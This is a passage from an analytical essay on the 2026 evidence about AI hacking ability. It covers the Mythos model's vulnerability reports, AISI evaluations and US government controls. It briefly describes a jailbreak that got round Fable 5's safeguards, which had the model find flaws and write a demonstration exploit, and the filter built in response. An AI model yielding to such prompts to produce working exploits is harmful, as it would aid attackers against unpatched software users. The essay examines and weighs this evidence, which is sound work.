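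Schneier and Lie made a mistake of their own when they wrote that Mythos had produced "181 usable attacks" on Firefox. Mythos had succeeded in 181 attempts to exploit a set of already patched flaws. An exploit for the JavaScript engine also does not get an attacker through the browser's other defences.

Anthropic published more figures on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating.

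About 9 per cent of the checked reports were false alarms, which is good. This is not the figure Schneier and Lie wanted, though, because Mythos had presumably discarded some of its own reports first. The severity ratings also look less reliable than they did in April, since almost a third of the real flaws were less serious than Mythos had rated them.

Mythos produced less impressive results on curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and has more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, described a scan of its 178,000 lines of code that somebody with access to Mythos ran for him. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team decided that three were false alarms about behaviour the documentation already described, and that the fourth was an ordinary bug. The fifth was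 a real vulnerability of low severity.

Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". But curl was an unusually hard test. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. Stenberg also saw only one scan, which someone else had run, and he acknowledged that Mythos might do better on other software.

In November curl had a second scan, this time by an Anthropic service whose underlying model Stenberg did not know. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he reported that his team accepted five of the 45 vulnerabilities the service claimed.

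| Scan | Vulnerabilities claimed | Vulnerabilities confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos on open-source projects, May | 1,752 checked, all rated high or critical | 1,587 (91%), of which 1,094 were high or critical |
| Mythos on curl, May | 5 | 1 (20%), low severity |
| Anthropic's scanning service on curl, November | 45 | 5 (11%), all low severity |

The November result is better than it looks, because 41 of the 45 reports, or 91 per cent, described genuine bugs, although the team did not consider 36 of them security problems. Anthropic's checkers had accepted almost the same share in May, so part of the gap may depend on who decides what counts as a vulnerability, and curl had recently raised its own standard. Stenberg called the reports high quality but "way too eager" to describe bugs as vulnerabilities.

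### Whether smaller models could do the same

AISLE, a start-up that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, provided a kind of baseline that nobody had provided for GPT-4. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described giving eight small or cheap models the FreeBSD code that Mythos had exploited. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder; one model worked out the whole problem, while another labelled the code secure.

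But Fort's team had isolated the function that contained the flaw and told the models where its data came from. Mythos had to find the right place in a large program by itself. Fort acknowledged that the tests did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

The small models also had trouble recognising safe code. Fort gave six of them the patched version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, they reported a flaw that was no longer there. A company that scanned all its software with such a model would spend a lot of time on false alarms unless it had a good way to filter them.

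The models differed more clearly on the FreeBSD exploit. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at a time, so Mythos split the instructions across 15 requests. When Fort's team explained the problem to the smaller models, none of them proposed this. Several suggested other approaches that looked plausible, but nobody tested them on a real machine.

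Semgrep, which sells software for checking code, ran a test closer to Anthropic's. Its *Needles and haystacks* reports that when Semgrep gave models an entire file containing a flaw Mythos had found, none of them found it. They came closer when given only the function containing the flaw, but none identified it reliably until they had read a precise description of how it worked. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the forum post on the Glasswing decision, cited this result and complained that people had used AISLE's test to support far more than AISLE had claimed.

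Fort replied in a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* that his critics were confusing a small experiment with AISLE's real record. The company had found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, and more than 180 across some 30 projects, using a range of models and without depending on Anthropic's. That record is a better argument than the test of eight models because it shows that a well-built system could find serious flaws before Mythos existed, though it doesn't show that the system could exploit them as well as Mythos did.

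The press exaggerated the sceptical result, as it had exaggerated the alarming ones in 2024. The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* said that small open models were hunting the same bugs, but left out that the models had been shown where to look. The article did note that Mythos might still be better at building exploits. Many reports on the April 2024 paper had similarly left out that GPT-4 could read a description of each flaw.

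### Firefox and the cost of looking

Mythos's most impressive public result was in Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that one release of the browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called 271 "an extraordinary number".

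Anthropic pointed out that this was more than ten times the 22 flaws Mozilla had fixed after an earlier scan with Opus 4.6. But after the first batch of fixes, Mozilla also built its own system to run many copies of a model at once, have them test their guesses, and remove duplicate reports. Mozilla credited both this system and the better models, and it had already found many flaws by running Opus in the new system. To separate the effects of the system and the model, Mozilla would have to run Opus and Mythos on the same files with the same budget.

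Mozilla also explained that it does not usually build an exploit to test whether a flaw is usable. It gives a high rating to certain kinds of memory error and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit any of them. This is sensible for a browser maker, but it means that the 180 flaws rated high have not all been proven usable in an attack on Firefox. An attacker would usually need to combine several flaws.

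Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, found the same difficulty across the software industry. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded high and critical flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The increase coincided with the arrival of Mythos, but also with up to $100 million in free use of it. If thousands of engineers suddenly start searching their code with any decent model, they will find more flaws. Epoch AI therefore considered it unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, though it credited the model with fewer false alarms.

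### Whether Mythos was ahead of trend

Epoch AI was much more confident that Mythos was better at exploiting flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and fitted a trend line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos scored what the trend predicted for a model released about seven months later. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 3 to 13 months, so the jump was probably real but its size is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

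Some people had thought the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributed this partly to an early version of Mythos that really was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The gap was wide on two newer and harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic had supported the development of both tests, but the UK government's tests also contributed a good deal to the jump.

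The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was not a break in the trend after accounting for its greater size and the time since earlier models. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because if developers suddenly become able to train much larger models, progress can speed up over time even though each increase in size brings the usual improvement. A government deciding when to act needs to know how fast models are improving over time, since attackers will care when a capable model arrives, whatever its size.

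In June, Schneier (2026) took a harder line in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that Schneier couldn't know this without the data he was criticising Anthropic for withholding. The reader was right, and in 2024 Rohlf had made the same mistake as Schneier.

Some people who had spread the claims also had second thoughts. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, made a video explaining Mythos within days of the announcement and was later asked to defend it against the charge of alarmism. In his *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50".

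### The missing patches

Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, but a known flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a patch and users install it. Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, that Anthropic's public count on 22 May showed 1,596 flaws reported to open-source projects and 97 patched.

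Schneier found "something fishy" in the low number of patches. In its May update, Anthropic had attributed the low number to many reports being recent, some maintainers fixing flaws without announcing it, and others having more reports than they could handle. A few maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches soon.

The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger after five months and concluded that its figures "just don't reconcile", but told readers not to doubt that AI tools are valuable for finding flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. If this ledger counts the same things as the May dashboard, fixes roughly doubled while reports tripled, and the share fixed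 fell from 6 to 4 per cent.

Flaws can be real even if few of them get fixed. Curl's team dealt with about 30 of the 41 real problems from its November scan within weeks, but this took intense work, and the problems were mostly bugs that no user had ever noticed. A project with fewer people might reasonably leave such bugs unfixed. Still, every serious flaw that remains unpatched is available to whoever gets the next capable model, so Glasswing gave open-source projects less protection than the number of findings suggests.

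### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tested Mythos independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a "step up" at a time when AI systems were already improving quickly. AISI used two kinds of test. In *capture-the-flag* challenges, the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a *cyber range*, which is a simulated network of several machines, it has to find and carry out a whole attack step by step.

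In April Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert capture-the-flag tasks and became the first AI model to complete the simulated attack on a company network, as Digital Today reported. But the network was small and weakly defended. Quinn, writing for the Scottish technology site Digit, stressed that AISI could not tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

AISI tested a newer version of Mythos in May. The model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the company network, called The Last Ones, and in 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, according to the institute's figures in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but three successes on Cooling Tower are enough to show that Mythos could complete the range.

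### Evidence from real attacks

In May most security practitioners who spoke to the press were calmer than government officials. Isaac Evans, the head of Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), and his company's own test had supported Anthropic against AISLE. But he thought the official response went beyond what anyone knew about the model's use in real attacks. Early users also said that people still had to direct the new models and check their work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

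One reason to worry about Mythos was its speed. Most attacks use known flaws that the target has not yet patched, and a patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old version. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos could work backwards from patches to exploits, and that each exploit it built for Windows cost about $2,000. A company that takes a month to test and install its patches is exposed for much longer than Mythos needs to build an exploit.

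Attackers may not need Mythos to find flaws. Axios reported that some open-source models were already finding bugs at a similar level, though no model in Semgrep's test found the flaw when it had to search the whole file. Glasswing limited access to Mythos but could not stop anyone from searching for flaws with a downloaded model.

An AI agent may have done part of the work in the attack on British schools that Bitdefender described in November. Bitdefender could not tell which model was involved, so the case doesn't show whether the attackers had anything as capable as Mythos.

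### The 2024 dispute two years later

None of this supplies the evidence that was missing in 2024. Mythos can write an exploit without internet access, but that doesn't show whether GPT-4 wrote its own exploits or copied them from the web. If anything, the 2026 tests make the old papers look worse, because Anthropic used a container without internet access and AISLE needed only days to publish a comparison with cheaper models.

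The later evidence does show that Rohlf's denial of danger remained defensible for about a year but not for two. The denial covered only the best models of April 2024, but it still fitted the weak CVE-Bench scores of March 2025. By February 2026 an OpenAI model had solved most of that test, and in April Mythos took over a simulated company network.

That is not much time for a government to draft, pass and enforce a law. A government that believed Rohlf in 2024 and waited for proof would have started work at about the time the capable models arrived. This is a good reason to have prepared, for instance by paying for tests like AISI's. It doesn't follow that anyone should have restricted GPT-4, which was not the model to worry about.

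Rohlf had already adjusted his position before Mythos appeared. In his August 2025 CSET paper, he accepted that leading models could generate exploits for simple web flaws. The tone differs from that of his 2024 posts, but the paper doesn't contradict them, since he was writing about newer models.

Kang's position needed less revision. He had told Dark Reading in 2024 that GPT-4 did nothing an expert human couldn't do. Two years later, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla wrote almost the same about Mythos, saying it had seen no bug that "an elite human researcher" could not have found. But few organisations can hire an elite researcher, and none can hire hundreds for a month. Kang's group had also conceded in practice much of what Rohlf wanted by releasing CVE-Bench.

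Other sceptics changed their views more. Sean Heelan, who had debunked Anthropic's 2024 example, later used QuickJS to show that AI agents could write difficult exploits. Stenberg described the publicity for Mythos as marketing, but wrote in the same post that AI tools were significantly better at finding flaws than any earlier kind of code analyser. By November his team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl during 2026, compared with a total of 188 over the program's entire history up to May.

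Rohlf's other prediction, that AI would help defenders more because defence took more work than attack, is still unresolved. Carlini and colleagues agree with him about the long run, but think attackers might gain first if AI companies release their models carelessly. So far, AI has reduced the work of finding flaws much more than the work of fixing them. Mozilla needed more than 100 people to write and review its patches, and most of the open-source projects on Anthropic's list have far fewer.

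## The government controls of 2026 and the evidence behind them

Within two months of the Mythos announcement, the US government had started to control AI models directly, first through requests and then through orders. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. No law requires a permit to release a model, but a leading company that releases one without the government's approval takes a serious risk.

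Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though he conceded that no single step created one. Licensing is close to the strictest control there is, so officials should have had strong evidence for it, but they published very little.

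### The order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

The version he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back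 from the partners' access, which may come before public release, though news reports often described them as 30 days before public release. The order says that nothing in the section containing these instructions authorises mandatory licensing.

It also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which was a sensible response to the backlog of unpatched flaws that Mythos had produced.

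The order gives almost no evidence for any of this. It says that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations", but names no model, test, attack or study. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), written for clients of the law firm Jenner & Block, says the order followed reports that the leading models could find and exploit flaws at scale. Conner went further and wrote that Mythos had triggered the order.

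He is probably right. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. That work therefore began about 21 April, two weeks after the company announced Mythos Preview. By the time Trump signed the order, outsiders had confirmed much of what Anthropic claimed, so officials did not have to take the company's word for it. The evidence was good enough for a voluntary testing scheme, though the order cited none of it.

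Future evidence may be harder to check because the new test is classified. The government can share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but everyone else will have to trust the agency that ran the test.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, with filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a prompting method that gets round a model's safeguards.

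Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. According to two people familiar with Amazon cited by Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies contacted senior officials by the next morning, according to The Decoder.

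Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and said only that there was a "national security threat". At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

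Officials gave three accounts of their reasons. In the letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy. When they spoke to Anthropic, officials talked about the jailbreak. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a congressional hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his office had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre elsewhere in the department. He also said no other department had needed to review the decision, S&P Global (2026) reported.

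All three accounts could be true, since a foreign spy might use a jailbreak to reach abilities that Anthropic had tried to block. But none of them came with evidence that outsiders could examine. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay on the legal basis for the controls, the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also calls it odd that Lutnick cited a rule about a few hostile countries and then applied it to foreigners from every country. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that officials suspected Chinese access to Mythos, but the outlet behind that report could not establish the basis for the suspicion.

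Kessler's account is also harder to accept if, as a person close to Anthropic told Reuters, the government tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. The government would then have reversed its view of the model within three days, and the only new evidence anyone has described is what Amazon and the other companies passed on.

### What Amazon's report showed

Anthropic first said, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. Its later, fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) was that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

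Anthropic then tried weaker models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

This comparison is the baseline Rohlf asked for in 2024, and it weakened the case for control. If a hacker could get the same help from half a dozen models already on sale, withdrawing Fable did not take that help away. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so Amazon or CAISI could repeat the comparison. According to The Decoder, Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

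The comparison covers only one jailbreak, and officials might reasonably have worried that someone would find a *universal* jailbreak, which would unlock most of the model's hacking ability at once. Anthropic expected people would probably find one eventually, though it knew of none for Fable. That worry would be an argument for restricting any model with such abilities and imperfect safeguards, and Amazon's report adds little to it.

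Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 security leaders signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions, on the grounds that the restrictions had taken "the best models away from defenders". One signatory, Bruce Schneier, denied that same month that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

### The return of the models

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations without a licence, while the restrictions on Fable stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the arrangement as part of an "ad hoc" regulatory regime. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented"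 by the models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July.

Lutnick's "now" suggests that something had changed, and the main change anyone described was a new filter. Anthropic had trained it to recognise Amazon's technique, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked more harmless programming requests. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's own account could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found, so the filter can't have done much to keep that information from an attacker. It may have mattered more as a change that both sides could cite.

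CAISI also tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought the safeguards in place when the government acted were strong.

The legal basis was also doubtful. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. According to the Harvard essay, letting someone send prompts to a model may not count as exporting it, since the user never receives the weights or the source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that he appeared to be using export law in a significant new way (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later, the company Legion Legaltech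 sued.

The most serious objection to the decision, raised in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, is that it was made without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. A threshold lets others show when an agency has misjudged a particular model. Without one, nobody can say what Anthropic would have had to prove.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

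OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it offered the model to a small group of partners, at what it said was the government's request. It had shown officials its plans and what the model could do, and told them who the partners were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news". On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

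Officials don't appear to have publicly explained the request. They had seen OpenAI's demonstration, and Axios mentioned government reviews that OpenAI considered unsustainable, so the decision probably rested on both company evidence and official testing. Neither the results nor the standard is public, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.6 passed a test on 8 July that it would have failed on 26 June.

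The delay lasted only twelve days, but this case fits Conner's description best. OpenAI had a product ready, held it back because the government asked, and released it when the government agreed. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic after a refusal. Kessler described this pressure himself when he told Congress that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the June order.

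In one respect, the system gave companies less protection than real licensing would. A licence usually comes with written conditions, and the holder can appeal if the government takes it away. Anthropic lost Fable even though it had apparently received approval before the launch.

### The secret framework

Agencies finished the voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner's October analysis listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, such as which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it.

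The nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, then sued to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed the request to the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join the clearinghouse, the names of the "trusted partners", and the legal authority for these arrangements.

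The administration refused to release any of its records on the AI testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that officials had declined despite a September agreement with a nonprofit. The government's index of the withheld material, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, seven of which are the framework itself. The government withheld the framework under exemptions that cover classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal advice and deliberation.

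Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models on them and the scores would mean nothing. But disclosing the framework's legal authority, or how a company can challenge a decision, would not help a hacker. The exemption for internal deliberation is also an odd fit for a finished document that companies were expected to follow.

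Richard Clarke complained in 2010 that the best evidence of cyber danger was secret. In 2026, the government withheld both the evidence and the rules.

Conner also asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI has published some of the most useful independent tests of American models. If the framework cut off AISI's access, the public would lose those tests, and the American tests that replaced them would be classified.

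### Open-weight models

These measures did not restrict open-weight models, which critics such as Rohlf and LeCun had most reason to worry about. The June letter restricted two closed models, and GPT-5.6 was also closed. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework takes a hands-off approach to open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted there, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese open models, because it depends on developers who want to cooperate with Washington.

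That is consistent with NTIA's advice in 2024 not to restrict open weights, but the government may also have had little choice. A company can switch off a closed model in an evening, as Anthropic did, but it can't recall published weights. Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on such models can work only at certain chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) argued in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate them. The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on the makers of the most powerful models, including open ones, but does not ban publishing weights.

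Whether the omission matters depends on how good the open models are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best public measurement. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and measured the lag as the time between the release of closed models that performed about as well and the release of the open ones.

The institute used 70 short hacking tasks, ranging in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded beginner to requiring an expert, with five attempts at each. It also used The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos had completed in April. Attacking that network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table gives the results and AISI's estimate of the cost of one run on the network.

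| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated network | Cost of a network run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

AISI concluded that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 but slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the network, DeepSeek's model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best closed model of its time, so DeepSeek's lag there must be longer than seven months.

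The true gap could be smaller or larger. AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also treated the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it had fewer networks and could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it had lost track of a long job.

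The safeguards on the open models barely hindered the tests. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again. A run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For the same money, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although each would probably get less far.

On these figures, restricting closed models can give defenders only a few months, and this helps only if they use the time to fix things. If the lag held, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos was an unusually large jump and nobody knew how quickly open developers could repeat it. AISI had not yet tested Kimi K3.

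The evidence for limiting open weights is therefore much better than in February 2024, when every open model Fang and colleagues tested scored zero. AISI listed the benefits of open models alongside the risks and advised defenders to prepare, but it did not call for limits on open weights.

### Amodei's plan and the capture charge

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require the leading AI labs to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A lab with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

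Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had made a similar charge against Anthropic in October 2025, before Mythos existed. The charge is worth testing because a company can believe its warnings and still profit from the rules it proposes.

Parts of the plan would favour large companies. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small lab roughly as much as a big one, so they take a larger share of the small lab's budget. Anthropic already has teams that do this work, while a newcomer trying to catch up with the leading labs would have to build them first.

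The waiting period, by contrast, would delay whichever lab has the strongest model and let the labs behind it catch up. If American companies waited 60 to 90 days and Chinese ones did not, the open-weight developers could make up between a quarter and three quarters of the lag that AISI measured. It would be strange for Anthropic to want this if it aimed to get rid of open models. It would make more sense if Amodei thought the danger was real, or if he expected the wait to apply to foreign labs eventually.

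Anthropic's response to the June affair is better evidence for the charge. It proposed a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Other companies could join, but the largest were involved first. The scale's first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. This is a good test, and close to what Rohlf wanted. The jailbreak that had just led to Anthropic losing its newest product would score very low on it.

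The June action fits poorly with the view that Anthropic was steering policy. The company lost its two best models for more than two weeks, soon after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, while OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order might put investors off. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts", so it objected to how the government had used such a power rather than to the power itself.

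The capture theory can't be tested if a company's gains and losses both count as proof of its influence, as they would if a defender explained Anthropic's losses as a scheme that went wrong. That explanation is still possible. The clearest report of industry pressure on the rules in 2026 concerns the calls before the May order, one of them reportedly made by Sacks. Those calls led to a weaker order.

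### Control that followed the claims and control they caused

Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the June order on itself. He wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition in every press release, "eventually a government takes you at ...". This is his guess about what officials were thinking, and the published accounts of Lutnick's letter do not mention Anthropic's publicity.

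At least two other explanations fit the same events. One is that Amazon's report prompted the government to act. Officials had known about Mythos for two months and had apparently approved Fable, then acted the day after Jassy's call. Despite what Kessler said about phone calls, they probably would not have acted on 12 June without that one. The other explanation is that the administration was hostile to Anthropic. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk in March. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

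Hostility can't easily explain the whole policy, because OpenAI had no such feud with the administration and still had to limit its release of GPT-5.6. It may explain why Anthropic got 90 minutes, although Anthropic had also refused a request to withdraw the model, whereas OpenAI had agreed to the request it received.

The June order on Fable is the closest case yet to what Rohlf feared, since a drastic control followed within about a day of an alarming claim that the public could not check. But Rohlf blamed research that academics published without the data, whereas Amazon had passed its findings to Anthropic and the government privately. Publishing the findings might even have helped, because outsiders could then have run the same prompts on weaker models within hours and told officials what they found.

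The 2024 papers had no visible influence on these controls. The executive order does not cite them or any other study, and the public accounts of Lutnick's letter and Kessler's testimony do not mention them. By 2026 officials had Mythos to consider and did not need claims about GPT-4.

The documents support a stronger conclusion about the executive order, which is that Anthropic's announcement probably caused it, or at least determined when it came. Anthropic announced a capability, talks with the government began about two weeks later, and the resulting order dealt with exactly that capability. Officials could have relied on Anthropic's claims, AISI's tests, or their own classified work, and whether weak evidence moved them depends on which they used. The government has refused to release 30 records, including a draft of the order dated 24 May.
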